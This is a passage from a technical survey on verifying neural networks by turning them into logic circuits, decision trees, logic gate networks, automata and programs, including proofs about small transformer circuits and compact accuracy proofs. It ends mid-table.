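The compiler D4 failed on 672 of 4,656 benchmark formulas, many of which describe configurable software. Zeyen and colleagues compiled approximate circuits for 114 of those 672, but the guaranteed bounds on the number of satisfying assignments were often extremely far apart. A sampling method gave intervals typically billions of times narrower, but only 85% of them contained the true count. If a neural network is written as clauses, leaving out those that define a hidden neuron would let that neuron be on or off regardless of the input. The resulting proofs would be sound, but doing this for many neurons would probably cause a large number of false alarms.

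Other approximations can err in either direction. *Where to Approximate in Neurosymbolic Inference?* sorts them by the step that introduces the error: compiling the separate conditions, conjoining them, or treating the remaining pieces as independent. Independence is the most common assumption and can be arbitrarily wrong. If X is true half the time, multiplying the probabilities of "X" and "not-X" gives 1/4 for a combination that can't happen. The paper's pipelines instead conjoin tensor trains and compress the products. Their probability estimates are orders of magnitude more accurate than those of earlier methods, but they don't prove that an event is impossible.

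### Functions with no small approximation

Allowing errors doesn't always make a small circuit possible. De Colnet and Mengel proved that, for every ε below 1/2, some functions need a d-DNNF with 2^Ω(n) gates even for a weak ε-approximation under uniform inputs. At ε = 1/2, a constant circuit is enough, because either 0 or 1 is right on at least half of the inputs.

For strong approximation, they proved an exponential lower bound for every ε below 1. Their functions output 1 when an input passes m = n/100 parity checks, each of which requires an even number of the variables in some group to be on. One parity check has a tiny OBDD, but a well-chosen set of them is hard to combine:

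1. A d-DNNF with s gates divides the inputs it accepts into at most s blocks that don't overlap. Each block joins a condition on one group of variables to a condition on the rest, and each group has at least a third of the variables.
2. A block without errors contains at most 2^(n−2m+2) inputs, but at least 2^(n−m) inputs pass all the checks. An exact circuit therefore needs at least 2^m/4 blocks.
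3. A block can contain more correct inputs than this only if it also takes in at least one wrong input for each extra correct one. A strong ε-approximation therefore still needs at least (1 − ε)2^m/4 gates.

With ε = 0.1, this gives about 236,000 gates for 2,000 variables, which is no obstacle, but about 3 × 10^29 for 10,000 variables. The constant 0 is a good weak approximation of the same functions because very few inputs pass all the checks.

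The result applies to networks because a step network can compute each parity check with O(n) neurons and combine the answers with one more. Some networks of polynomial size therefore have no small strong approximation as a d-DNNF. But the proof relies on determinism, and de Colnet and Mengel left the case of DNNFs open. A DNNF is enough to prove absence for properties that fix some of the inputs, so their bounds don't rule out small upper circuits for that purpose.

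### Decision trees that imitate a network

For networks that control something, researchers often train a decision tree to copy the network and then verify the tree. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, introduced an influential method called VIPER:

1. Run the network and record the situations it meets and the actions it chooses.
2. Train a tree on these examples. Situations in which a bad action would cost a lot of reward appear more often in the training data.
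3. Run the tree, and label the situations it meets with the actions the network would have chosen.
4. Add these examples to the data and repeat. Keep the tree that performs best.

Step 3 matters because a small mistake can take the tree into situations the network never meets. The researchers obtained trees with fewer than 1,000 nodes that performed as well as the networks. For a toy version of Pong, a solver found a case in which the tree missed the ball. After the researchers made the paddle slightly longer, they could prove that the tree never loses. For CartPole, they used a linear approximation of the physics to prove that the pole stays up for ten steps. None of these proofs about the trees carries over to the networks.

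In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, Farooq and Iqbal (2026) show how hard it is to carry a result from an approximation back to the original network. They trained networks to control five drones on a 20-by-20 grid and approximated them with decision trees of about 1,800 internal nodes each. The trees chose the same action as the networks in 97.9% of held-out situations. A model checker, which computes the probability of events in a random process, calculated a 0.3% collision probability for the trees, below the chosen limit of 1%.

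If a tree and a network disagree with probability ε at each step, the network's collision probability over H steps is at most the tree's plus H × ε. If the tree's collision probability is 0.003 and the two disagree 2.1% of the time, the bound over 200 steps is 0.003 + 200 × 0.021, or about 4.2. This is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1. To guarantee a collision probability below 1%, the tree would have to agree with the network more than 99.996% of the time.

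Farooq and Iqbal therefore simulated the networks directly and found collisions in 0.2% of runs. This is reassuring, but it is ordinary testing that doesn't require the trees. The model of the trees also contains estimates, such as how neighboring drones usually behave, so they don't claim that its probabilities are guaranteed upper limits. All the results assume that the drones start at uniformly random positions, and drones that start close together could collide more often.

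Deploying the tree instead of the network avoids the transfer problem, but the tree still has to pass verification. In *VESPA*, König, Marton and colleagues (2026) tested six tree-based controllers for CartPole, three made with VIPER and three trained directly as trees. All had near-perfect average scores. Like Chang and colleagues' box method, the verifier slightly overestimates the set of states the system can reach, so a "safe" verdict is a proof, but an "unsafe" one may be a false alarm. All six passed for the ten steps that Bastani and colleagues had considered. None passed for 200 steps, and one passed for only 27.

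At least two of the failures were real. One tree dropped the pole or left the track from 12 of 100 million random starting states. A test with 1,000 random starts would have about a 0.01% chance of finding such a failure.

König and colleagues then retrained the directly trained trees, starting from states that had led to failures. On a version of MountainCar, none of the original trees passed verification. After retraining, 53 of 60 runs ended with a proof that the car reaches the goal within 200 steps from every allowed starting position. Retraining without the failure states produced 46 proofs, so much of the improvement came from further training alone. For CartPole, the average number of verified steps rose from 63.8 to at least 92.7, but the average score fell from 496 to 423 out of 500. No run produced a proof for all 200 steps, and the verifier ran out of memory in 40 of 48 runs.

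## Training a network that is already a logic circuit

Most of the methods so far start with a trained network and look for a circuit that matches it. The alternative is to train a logical circuit from the start. Engineers mainly do this for speed, because chips run logic gates directly and can classify an image in a few billionths of a second. It is also useful for verification because the circuit we check is the one we deploy, so no translation step can introduce errors.

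### Logic gate networks

A logic gate network consists of layers of two-input gates. In the original design, each gate takes its inputs from randomly chosen points in the previous layer, and these connections are set before training and never change. Training only determines which of 16 possible functions each gate computes. There are 16 because a two-input truth table has four rows, and each row can contain 0 or 1. The functions include "and", "or", "exclusive or", the two constants, and those that pass on one input unchanged.

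The example neuron from the first section needs four gates: "A and B", "A or B", a gate that joins the second of these with not-C, and a final "or". Finding such gates by trial and error is hopeless for large networks, and gradient descent can't choose between discrete options. *Deep Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (2022) therefore makes the choice gradual:

1. Extend each gate to inputs between 0 and 1. For example, "a and b" becomes ab, and "a exclusive-or b" becomes a + b − 2ab.
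2. Give each gate 16 trainable numbers z₁ to z₁₆, and use a softmax to turn them into shares that add up to 1: pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ).
3. During training, let the gate output the weighted average of all 16 functions, Σᵢ pᵢgᵢ(a, b), and adjust the numbers by gradient descent.
4. After training, keep the function with the largest share and discard the other 15. This step is called hardening.

The network divides its last layer into equal groups, one per class, counts the 1s in each group, and picks the class with the highest count. Numeric inputs usually get the thermometer coding described earlier.

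### Truth-table networks

*Truth Table Net* (Benamira, Peyrin and colleagues, 2024) keeps ordinary real-valued weights but limits each filter to at most 16 input bits and one output bit. A program can run a filter on all of its possible inputs, at most 2^16 = 65,536, in under a millisecond and record the results in a table. It then simplifies the table into a list of clauses. For up to 12 inputs it can find an optimal list, and for 13 to 16 it finds one that is compact but not necessarily optimal. *LogicNets* (2020) had already tabulated low-precision neurons with few inputs in this way.

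One example is a four-input filter with 20 weights. Its truth table contains a single 1, so the filter outputs 1 only when x₃ is on and x₀, x₁ and x₂ are off. Each filter has its own hidden layer, so it can compute functions that no single neuron can, such as parity. The network's last layer is an ordinary weighted sum of the filters' outputs.

*Neural Network-Based Rule Models With Truth Tables* (2023) extracts readable rules from such a network. The first two steps, extracting the rules and shortening them, preserve every decision. The third reduces the number of rules and may lower accuracy somewhat, so a verifier should use the rules from the second step.

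### Accuracy and gate counts

The table compares networks on MNIST digits and on CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs in ten classes. The first three rows come from *Convolutional Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (Petersen, Kuehne and colleagues, 2024).

| Network | MNIST accuracy | Gates | CIFAR-10 accuracy | Gates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original logic gate network | 98.47% | 384,000 | 62.14% | 5.12 million |
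| Truth-table network | 98.02% | 360,000 | 70.75% | 189 million |
| Petersen and colleagues | 99.35% | 1.27 million | 86.29% | 61 million |
| *Learning Compact Boolean Networks* | 99.38% | 251,000 | 72.56% | 1.08 million |

Petersen and colleagues arrange the gates into small trees that slide across the image like convolution filters. They also initialize each gate to mostly pass its input through, which preserves signals across 23 layers. A binarized network with almost the same CIFAR-10 accuracy, 86.28%, needed 1.78 billion gates.

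Papers can report different gate counts for the same model. *Learning Compact Boolean Networks* reports up to 47 times fewer operations than the largest earlier MNIST model, listed there at 6.2 million. Petersen and colleagues, who built that model, count 1.27 million, which would make the saving about tenfold.

The two papers also disagree about whether the larger CIFAR-10 models are logical circuits. *Learning Compact Boolean Networks* excludes them because they extract image features with floating-point arithmetic. Petersen and colleagues write that they convert the feature extractors, which are fixed edge and curvature detectors, into gates and include them in the totals. Anyone verifying these models would have to settle this, because a proof that starts from the extracted features doesn't directly cover changes to the pixels.

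Accuracy drops quickly on harder tasks. Benamira and colleagues' network reaches 41% on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. In *Overcoming Kernel Redundancy for Scaling Logic Gate Networks*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) report that the best logic gate network they tested reaches 13.35% on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes. They acknowledge that logic gate networks still trail ordinary ones.

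### What hardening changes

Suppose that after training, a gate has a 40% share of "and", 30% of "or" and 30% of "exclusive or". If only one input is on, its soft output is 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6. If both are on, it is 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7, and if neither is on, it is 0. Rounding these outputs would give "or", but hardening picks "and" because it has the largest share. Later layers therefore receive signals that differ from those in training, as they do when steps replace sigmoids.

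Yousefi, Plesner and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, studied this problem in a CIFAR-10 network with 12 layers of 256,000 gates. After two days of training, about half the gates were still almost as far from settling on one function as at the start. Hardening can lower the accuracy of such networks by about 3%, and this gap grew with depth. To reduce it, they added random noise to each gate's 16 numbers and computed the output using only the function with the highest result, while the soft mixture still guided training. This shrank the gap by 98%, got every gate to settle on one function and made training 4.5 times faster.

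*Learning Compact Boolean Networks* instead hardens the convolutional layers one at a time, starting nearest the input, so that later layers learn from actual 0s and 1s. It also learns the wiring. Each of a gate's 16 candidates has its own pair of inputs, and once training has settled on one candidate for the gate, the program replaces the others with new random ones. A 512,000-gate network trained this way was slightly more accurate than a randomly wired one with 1.28 million gates.

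Hardening can be suboptimal even when it does not reduce accuracy. *Task-Aware Discretization of Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (2026) points out that keeping each gate's top choice does not necessarily give the best discrete network.

Adding gates doesn't reliably improve accuracy. Park and colleagues found that wider networks mostly learned near-copies of the same gate trees. They added a small logical circuit that uses each input to select the one group of gates that processes it. At the same total width, this raised CIFAR-10 accuracy from 68.56% to 70.28%, but adding layers still didn't improve it.

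### Exact but not tractable

A hardened network is a logical circuit from the start, but training doesn't give it the structure that makes questions easy to answer. We can build the example neuron from four gates in at least two ways:

- "(A and B) or (not-C and (A or B))"
- "(A or B) and (not-C or (A and B))"

The first circuit is decomposable but not deterministic, because both branches of the top or-gate are true when A and B are on and C is off. The second isn't even decomposable, because both branches of its top and-gate contain A and B. Nothing in gradient descent favors one over the other. In a large network, branches usually share variables, as they do when neurons become gates.

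Like step networks, logic gate networks can express any list of clauses, and m three-literal clauses need only 3m − 1 gates. Satisfiability, counting and equivalence are therefore as hard for these networks as for clause lists, and some of the networks have no small DNNF.

No one seems to have published an attempt to compile a trained logic gate network into an OBDD or a d-DNNF. Shi and colleagues' gate-by-gate method would apply without changes, since it accepts any logical circuit. However, random wiring suggests that compilation would be hard, because sparse random graphs usually have a treewidth proportional to their size. Convolutional networks, whose gates read nearby pixels, may be better candidates.

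Some researchers train the tractable form directly. *Learning Compact Boolean Networks* describes OBDD-Net, a 2025 method that represents an ordered decision diagram with continuous numbers during training and then extracts a discrete diagram. Komusiewicz, Schidler and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Minimum-Size BDDs*, look for the smallest decision diagram that fits a set of labeled examples. This problem is NP-complete, and their algorithm is efficient only when the diagram and certain other quantities are small. An ordered diagram trained directly is easy to query, but it must represent the whole task and still fit in memory.

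### Global robustness and fairness as a SAT question

Without a tractable circuit, we can still give the network to a SAT solver. Kresse, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification*, do this for two properties that cover all possible inputs, not just the neighborhood of one. Both have the same form. For every pair of inputs x and x′,

if x and x′ are similar and conf(x) > κ, then f(x) = f(x′)

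Here f(x) is the chosen class, and the confidence conf(x) is that class's share of all the 1s in the last layer. If one class gets 90 and the other 60, the confidence is 0.6. For global robustness, two inputs are similar if each numeric feature differs by at most ε thermometer steps and all other features are equal. For global fairness, the inputs differ in a sensitive attribute, such as gender, and in the experiments they are equal in everything else.

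A useful classifier has to change its decision somewhere. If it approves some incomes and refuses others, two neighboring incomes must get different decisions. The property therefore uses the threshold κ to forbid such a change only when the network is confident.

Kresse and colleagues turn the question into a formula as follows:

1. Write two copies of the network as clauses, one for x and one for x′.
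2. Require both inputs to be valid codes and similar to each other.
3. Pass each class's output bits through a sorting network, a fixed arrangement of gates that moves all the 1s to the front. The k-th sorted bit is then on exactly when at least k of the original bits are on, which makes the counts easy to compare.
4. Require the confidence on x to exceed κ and the two classes to differ.

Any solution is a pair of inputs that violates the property, and if no solution exists, the property holds. A binary search over κ then finds the lowest safe threshold to within 0.05.

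The researchers trained networks with three layers of 50 to 300 gates, using five random seeds for each size. They allowed eight hours per search. These are the results for fairness with respect to gender and ethnicity:

| Dataset | Records | Features | Classes | Layer sizes solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 1,000 | 16 | 2 | up to 100 gates |
| Adult (income) | 46,033 | 7 | 2 | all |
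| Law School | 21,982 | 9 | 2 | all |
| COMPAS (reoffending risk) | 60,798 | 8 | 3 | all |
| Adult, five income brackets | 195,665 | 7 | 5 | all |

For German Credit, the search for gender also finished for one model with 150 gates per layer. "Solved" means that the solver found the lowest safe confidence threshold. Applicants below that threshold have no guarantee of fairness, and they may be the borderline cases in which gender is most likely to change the decision.

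If the confidence threshold is too high for any valid input to reach, the guarantee holds trivially. This happened for robustness on the two-class Adult data with ε at 4 or 5. Kresse and colleagues checked for this problem and found that all the fairness thresholds were attainable.

More output gates slowed the solver considerably, while more gates in the earlier layers made little difference. After three layers of two-input gates, an output bit can depend on at most eight input bits, so its truth table has at most 256 rows. The hard part is therefore probably comparing the totals of many output bits that share inputs. But extra gates also improved accuracy most in the output layer. On the Adult data, enlarging that layer to 300 gates gave 83.4% accuracy, compared with 82.6% for enlarging the earlier layers.

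It isn't clear how much easier these networks are to verify than ordinary ones. Biswas and Rajan had earlier tested ordinary networks, with similar accuracy on two of the datasets, and every attempt to prove fairness either found a violation or timed out. But they used no confidence threshold, so they were trying to prove a stricter property. Kresse and colleagues couldn't reproduce the running times of the study closest to theirs, so they left out a direct comparison.

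Their largest networks have 900 gates, and for German Credit, most searches failed at 450. The 251,000-gate MNIST network is about 280 times as large as those 900-gate networks, and Petersen and colleagues' best CIFAR-10 network is about 68,000 times as large. A two-input gate needs up to four clauses, so two copies of the CIFAR-10 network could take 488 million clauses before adding the sorting networks.

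Checking a network's robustness to small changes in a single image is much easier. Benamira and colleagues report that this check takes about 10 milliseconds per image for truth-table networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, compared with about 100 seconds for leading verifiers of conventional networks.

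## Translating part of a language model's behavior into checkable logic

GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) from a vocabulary of about 50,000. There are about 10^47 possible ten-token sequences, and after each one the model scores every token that could come next. Compiling the whole model into a logical circuit is far from feasible, so researchers pick one narrow behavior, such as closing a quotation mark, and try to describe only that in logic.

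The work below produces formulas for a solver, programs, automata, or proven lower bounds on accuracy. None of these results is a tractable circuit, so the one-pass queries from the earlier sections don't apply to them directly.

### What a slice of behavior has to specify

A transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, keeps a list of numbers, called the residual stream, for each token. Attention heads add information from other tokens to this list, and blocks of ordinary neurons, called MLPs, process each token's numbers separately. The model then turns the last token's numbers into a score for each possible next token.

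A precise claim about a slice of this behavior needs four things:

- **The inputs.** These might be 1,280 listed prompts. The claim doesn't cover a prompt that isn't on the list.
- **The candidate outputs.** If these are a single and a double closing quote, the claim is only about which of the two scores higher. The model might prefer a third token to both.
- **The parts kept.** These are the heads, MLPs and connections that make up the model component circuit.
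- **What replaces the rest.** A removed connection can carry zeros, average values, or the values from another prompt.

*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) sets removed connections to zero. In the setup that *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (Tan, Maynard and colleagues, 2026) describes, a removed connection instead carries what the model computes for a corrupted version of the prompt. A circuit can reproduce the model's choices under one of these rules and fail to do so under the other.

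### An 8,000-parameter transformer

Somani trained a transformer with about 8,000 parameters and a vocabulary of 32 tokens on two tasks. In one, it chooses a single or double closing quote to match the opening one. In the other, it chooses a square or curly closing bracket. Each task has 128 possible inputs. The circuit for quotes has three connections and the one for brackets has six.

An SMT solver, which is a SAT solver extended with arithmetic, checked four properties of each circuit:

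- **Equivalence:** the circuit makes the same choice as a short reference program on every input.
- **Invariance:** changing irrelevant parts of the input never changes the choice.
- **Necessity:** for each connection, there is an input on which deleting it changes the choice.
- **Robustness:** the choice stays the same if every number in the final residual stream changes by up to 0.01.

All four properties held for both circuits, though Somani acknowledges that running the circuit on all 128 inputs is enough to settle equivalence. Somani counts necessity among the solver's contributions, but deleting each connection in turn and rerunning the 128 inputs would settle that too. Invariance only requires comparing pairs of results. Only robustness covers infinitely many cases.

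When nothing rescales the final residual stream, robustness has a simple formula. The score of token t is u_t · r + b_t, where r is the residual stream and u_t and b_t are fixed numbers for that token. Suppose the chosen token y leads t by a margin m. Changing every number in r by up to ε can reduce this lead by at most ε × Σᵢ|u_y,i − u_t,i|, so the choice is safe as long as

ε < m / Σᵢ|u_y,i − u_t,i|

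With more than two candidates, we take the smallest of these limits. For example, if r has two numbers, the tokens' weights differ by 3 and −1, and the lead is 0.8, the choice stays the same as long as each number in r changes by less than 0.8/(3 + 1) = 0.2. These changes are to numbers inside the network and may not correspond to any edit of the text.

Most transformers rescale the residual stream with layer normalization, which involves division and square roots. Somani first replaced this step with a piecewise-linear substitute. That worked for one trained model, but for a second model of the same design, the solver returned "unknown" on both tasks because half the inputs lay too close to a boundary between linear pieces. A model trained without normalization passed.

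Attention is also hard for solvers to handle because it multiplies variables together. Somani therefore replaced the circuit's attention heads with short programs that select tokens by identity and position. After ordinary retraining, the model performed well again but bypassed the programs, so removing them made no difference. The programs affected the model's behavior only when the training objective penalized bypassing them. Encoding the final quote circuit took about 31,000 logical statements per connection, compared with 113,000 for a circuit with ordinary attention and the substitute normalization.

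### A rebuilt circuit in a GPT-2-scale model

The larger experiment used a model the size of the smallest GPT-2, with 144 attention heads. Somani trained it with piecewise-linear activations and a form of attention that gives many tokens zero weight, then removed all 25 normalization layers during another 5,000 training steps. With these changes, its prediction loss was 3.206, compared with 3.134 for a standard model trained the same way.

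Somani first looked for circuits that already existed in this model. Each search chose a circuit using one set of prompts and tested it once on new ones:

| Search | Prompts used to choose the circuit | New prompts | Quotes correct | Brackets correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 256 | 256 | 256 | 247 |
| Second | 512 | 256 | 256 | 255 |
| Third | 768 | 512 | 511 | 512 |

In the third search, the quote circuit had 17 connections and got one prompt wrong. The bracket circuit got every prompt right, but it had 340 connections and included all 144 attention heads, so the search had hardly isolated anything. These results are measurements from running the circuits on test prompts, not proofs.

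Both tasks require finding the opening mark and choosing its partner. Somani concludes that the difference comes from how the model distributes the two behaviors among its parts, not from one algorithm being harder. If so, we can't tell from a task's description whether a small circuit for it exists.

Somani then built a circuit for quotes instead of looking for one:

1. List 1,280 prompts, half for each kind of quote. These were all the prompts from the third search.
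2. Replace two attention heads with programs that select tokens by identity and position.
3. Freeze every other parameter in the model, and train only the weights that carry the programs' results to and from the residual stream.
4. Search for a circuit again. One of the two programs turned out to be unnecessary, which left three connections: from the input to the first MLP, from there to the remaining program, and from the program to the output scores.
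5. Check the four properties, using exact fractions.

All four properties hold on the 1,280 prompts, and the smallest change that could affect any choice is about 0.015 per number. The whole check took 67 seconds and needed no search by the solver. Fixing the prompt also fixes which tokens the program selects and lets the checker compute whether each neuron's input is positive or negative, so only arithmetic is left. The method therefore amounts to evaluating the circuit on every listed prompt and applying the formula for robustness. Encoding the circuit without this simplification took about 494 seconds for a single prompt.

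The proof is about a rebuilt and calibrated model, so it doesn't show that the original attention heads worked like the programs. Before step 2, the model still made the right choice on 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts with both heads removed, so it had another way of closing quotes. Freezing the other parameters in step 3 prevented training from creating more alternatives but didn't remove the existing one. The proof therefore shows that the three connections are enough when everything else is set to zero, not that the complete model depends on them. The finished circuit had no separate set of test prompts, and Somani reports a counterexample outside the list.

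Another of Somani's methods trains a small ReLU network to imitate the original circuit, then uses a solver to compare the imitation with a proposed program. For quotes, the program matched every example used to choose it, but the solver found an input on which the program and the imitation disagreed, consisting of three tokens: a double quote with an exclamation mark on either side. For brackets, the solver proved that the two agree on every input in a limited domain. As with distilled decision trees, such a proof covers only the imitation unless someone also checks that the imitation matches the original circuit on every input in that domain.

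### Guarantees over continuous regions

Testing on a list of prompts doesn't show what happens on inputs between them. For image networks, Hadad and colleagues use a verifier to compare outputs across a whole region of inputs. Their algorithm finds a circuit by removing one part at a time, keeping each removal only if the verifier proves that the outputs stay within a chosen tolerance throughout the region.

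They compared this with the usual approach of testing each removal on sampled inputs. The networks are standard benchmarks for verification tools, and the parts are neurons for the handwritten digits and convolution filters for the rest:

| Images | Parts kept, sampling | Sampled circuits that hold throughout the region | Parts kept, proof | Time per proved circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 612 seconds |
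| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 2,971 seconds |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 991 seconds |
| Runways (TaxiNet) | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 180 seconds |

Sampling took less than a second per circuit, but on every dataset, more than half of the circuits it produced failed somewhere in the region. Keeping one to three more parts on average was enough to guarantee that a circuit would not fail anywhere in the region.

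The verifier can also vary the values that replace the removed parts. Hadad and colleagues allowed any values that the full network can produce for inputs in a region. Circuits chosen with zeros or averages in place of the removed parts passed this test in only 33% to 63% of cases, depending on the dataset and the rule.

Even a guaranteed circuit may not be the only one. Hadad and colleagues give the example of a network with inputs x₁ and x₂ and six parts, whose outputs it combines by "exclusive or":

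| Part | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | x₂ | x₁ | x₁ | x₁ ⊕ x₂ | x₁ ⊕ x₂ | 0 |

The repeated outputs cancel, so the network computes x₂. Parts 1, 2 and 3 together also compute x₂, and removing any one of them breaks the circuit. This circuit is still not minimal, because part 1 is enough by itself. Parts 2 and 4 form another exact circuit, from which nothing can be removed. Two people could therefore each prove that their circuit is faithful and irreducible, even though the two circuits share no parts.

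Hadad and colleagues proved that removing parts one at a time leads to an irreducible circuit if adding parts to a valid circuit never makes it invalid. Their combined guarantee, over a region of inputs and a region of replacement values, has this property when the two regions meet certain conditions. The guarantee still doesn't make the circuit unique. Tan and colleagues know of no established way to obtain unique or provably correct circuits for real-world transformers, so they test their methods on artificial models with known circuits that researchers built in.

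### Proving accuracy from an explanation

A circuit or an explanation can also help prove how often a network is right. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 transformers to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each has one attention head, no MLP and about 8,300 parameters. On average, they are right on 99.92% of the 16.8 million possible inputs.

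The researchers worked out how one of these models does this and confirmed that the others work in the same way. The head pays more attention to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each step up, and copies the number it attends to most. The effects of a number's position on attention and on copying are too small to matter much, as is the contribution of the direct path that bypasses the head.

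A proof combines a computation that produces a lower bound on the model's accuracy with a general argument that this bound never exceeds the true accuracy. The simplest proof runs the model on every input. A shorter one uses a property of transformers with a single attention layer. If the model is right on simpler sequences made of the largest number, the last number and at most one other number from the original sequence, it is also right on the original. The proof therefore covers combinations of three numbers instead of four. Covering only pairs requires grouping many numbers together and assuming the worst about the differences between them.

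| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Average accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2^47 | 99.92% |
| Three numbers at a time | 2^25 | 95.3% |
| Two numbers at a time | 2^21 | 70.2% |
| Two at a time, without the averaging step below | 2^21 | 34.9% |
| Two at a time, with a crude limit on the direct path | 2^21 | 0.0003% |

The averaging step deals with two contributions that depend on the same number. Suppose the first adds 10 to the right answer's lead when that number is small and subtracts 10 when it is large, while the second does the reverse, give or take 1. The worst possible total is −1. Adding their separate worst cases, −10 and −11, gives −21, which assumes that the number is large and small at once. To avoid this, we compute the second contribution's average for each value of the number, subtract it from the second, and add it to the first. The first is then always 0,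 the second is between −1 and 1, and their separate worst cases add up to −1.

### Does understanding shorten the proof?

Gross and colleagues conclude that shorter proofs seem to require and provide more understanding of the model's mechanism. They measured how much of a model each proof leaves unexplained by counting the free parameters needed to describe the model's behavior if the proof's assumptions are right. This count is about 2^30 for the proof that runs every input, 2^14 for the proof that considers three numbers at a time, and 2^12 to 2^13 for proofs that consider two. They also found that proofs of the same length gave tighter bounds for models that matched the explanation more closely. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) accordingly presents such proofs as a way to grade explanations for accuracy and simplicity.

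The size of the savings gives weaker support. Checking three numbers at a time instead of every input cuts the arithmetic by a factor of about four million, but Gross and colleagues describe that proof as using only a small amount of mechanistic understanding. Much of the proof rests on the architecture. The proofs that use the whole explanation cut the arithmetic by only another factor of about 16, and the accuracy they can prove falls from 95% to 70% or less. The trend is also inconsistent among these shortest proofs, since one version leaves about half as much unexplained as another but takes about twice as much arithmetic. The measure is also partly built into the result, because a proof that groups more cases together has fewer numbers left to examine.

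The most serious difficulty is that a proof must allow for small errors accumulating. The table of how strongly the model attends from each number to every other has a very simple structure, and a simple approximation of the whole table has little error. But the table is a product of several matrices. When Gross and colleagues approximated each matrix separately and assumed that the errors combined in the worst possible way, their bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the proof guaranteed essentially nothing. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up. If they are right, a deeper network could have no short proof even if people understand its mechanism well.

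In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) ran another test, using networks with one hidden layer instead of transformers. Each network takes two ways of rearranging five objects and predicts the result of doing one after the other. There are 120 rearrangements, so a network has 14,400 possible inputs.

The researchers' explanation implies that a perfect version of the network would treat all inputs alike, apart from relabeling. Their proof has three steps:

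1. Use the explanation to build this idealized network.
2. Run it once to find how far the right answer leads the others. Because of the symmetry, this lead is the same for every input.
3. For each input, calculate a limit on how much the real network's scores can differ from the ideal ones. If the lead is larger than this limit, the real network must be right.

For 100 trained networks, the proof took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for running every input. It guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 networks but 0% for roughly half, although running every input showed that those networks were right essentially all the time.

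A failed proof can be informative. Many of the networks with no useful guarantee lacked a feature that the explanation requires. An earlier explanation of the same kind of network, by Stander and colleagues, gave a limit of 0% in every case. That explanation had seemed to pass experiments that altered parts of a network, but Wu and colleagues got similar results on a network that it can't fit. They caution that a limit of 0% doesn't prove an explanation wrong, since the proof's assumptions may be needlessly pessimistic.

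In both studies, knowing the mechanism saved computation, but the resulting guarantee was weaker, or absent for many networks. Both used tasks small enough to check every input. Gross and colleagues chose sequences of four numbers because that was the longest length at which they could do this.

### Automata and programs from recurrent networks

A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time and carries a list of numbers, its hidden state, from each step to the next. If the hidden state takes only a few distinct values, the network is a finite automaton, which is a table that gives the next state and the output for every combination of state and input. In 2018, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav used queries and counterexamples to extract automata from recurrent networks. Shih, Darwiche and Choi later used a similar approach to learn decision diagrams from binarized networks.

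Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, go one step further and turn the automaton into a Python program:

1. Train the smallest recurrent network that gets every test example right.
2. Simplify its weights without changing what it computes.
3. Group the hidden states into clusters and label the clusters with bits or whole numbers.
4. Write out the table of transitions between clusters, and look for the shortest formulas that reproduce it.

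For a network that adds two binary numbers, the hidden states form four clusters, one for each combination of output bit and carry bit. If c is the carry and s and t are the next two digits, the program adds as people do by hand, outputting c XOR s XOR t and carrying 1 when at least two of the three are 1.

The method produced fully accurate programs for 32 of 62 tasks on lists of 10 or 20 items. The hidden state never needed more than 81 numbers, and one number was enough for 16 of the tasks. Some attempts failed because noise blurred the clusters. Others failed because the network stored a continuous quantity and so wasn't a finite automaton, as when it found the most common item in a list.

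Michaud and colleagues also used the verification language Dafny to prove that the addition program correctly adds binary numbers of any length. The proof covers the program but not the network, which they only tested.

Automata are the closest this work comes to a tractable circuit. For a fixed input length, an automaton with k states that reads one bit at a time unrolls into an OBDD with at most k nodes per level for each yes-or-no output. The addition program reads two bits per step, but if we test the bits in pairs from the lowest upwards, an OBDD for any bit of the sum needs at most three nodes per level. For two 32-bit numbers, each of these OBDDs has fewer than 200 nodes. Bryant's result about multiplication shows that not every arithmetic task has such small OBDDs.

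### Transformers as programs

Transformers read all the tokens of a sequence at once, so automata describe them less naturally. In 2021, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav proposed RASP, a programming language whose operations resemble those of a transformer, such as selecting earlier tokens and combining information about them. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues translate trained transformers into a version of this language in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026).

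The method first rewrites the transformer as a program that computes exactly the same function, assuming that a linear step can replace each layer normalization. This program has a variable for every path that information can take through the network, so its length grows exponentially with the network's size. The method then removes whatever has little effect on the output and, where possible, replaces the remaining tables of numbers with simple operations. For a transformer with four layers of four heads, trained to find the most common character in a string, the exact program has 16,201,616 lines. The simplified program has three lines, which count how often each character occurs and give the highest score to the most frequent.

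Unlike the first step, the simplification is not exact. Huang and colleagues count a translation as successful if the program makes the same predictions as the transformer on at least 90% of randomly sampled inputs of up to 150 tokens. Predictions for an input are the same only if they agree at every position that counted in training.

All the transformers were small, with up to four layers. Huang and colleagues trained them on strings of up to about 50 tokens and checked whether they still worked on longer ones:

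| Kind of task | Worked on longer strings? | Tasks | Successful translations |
|---|---|---|---|
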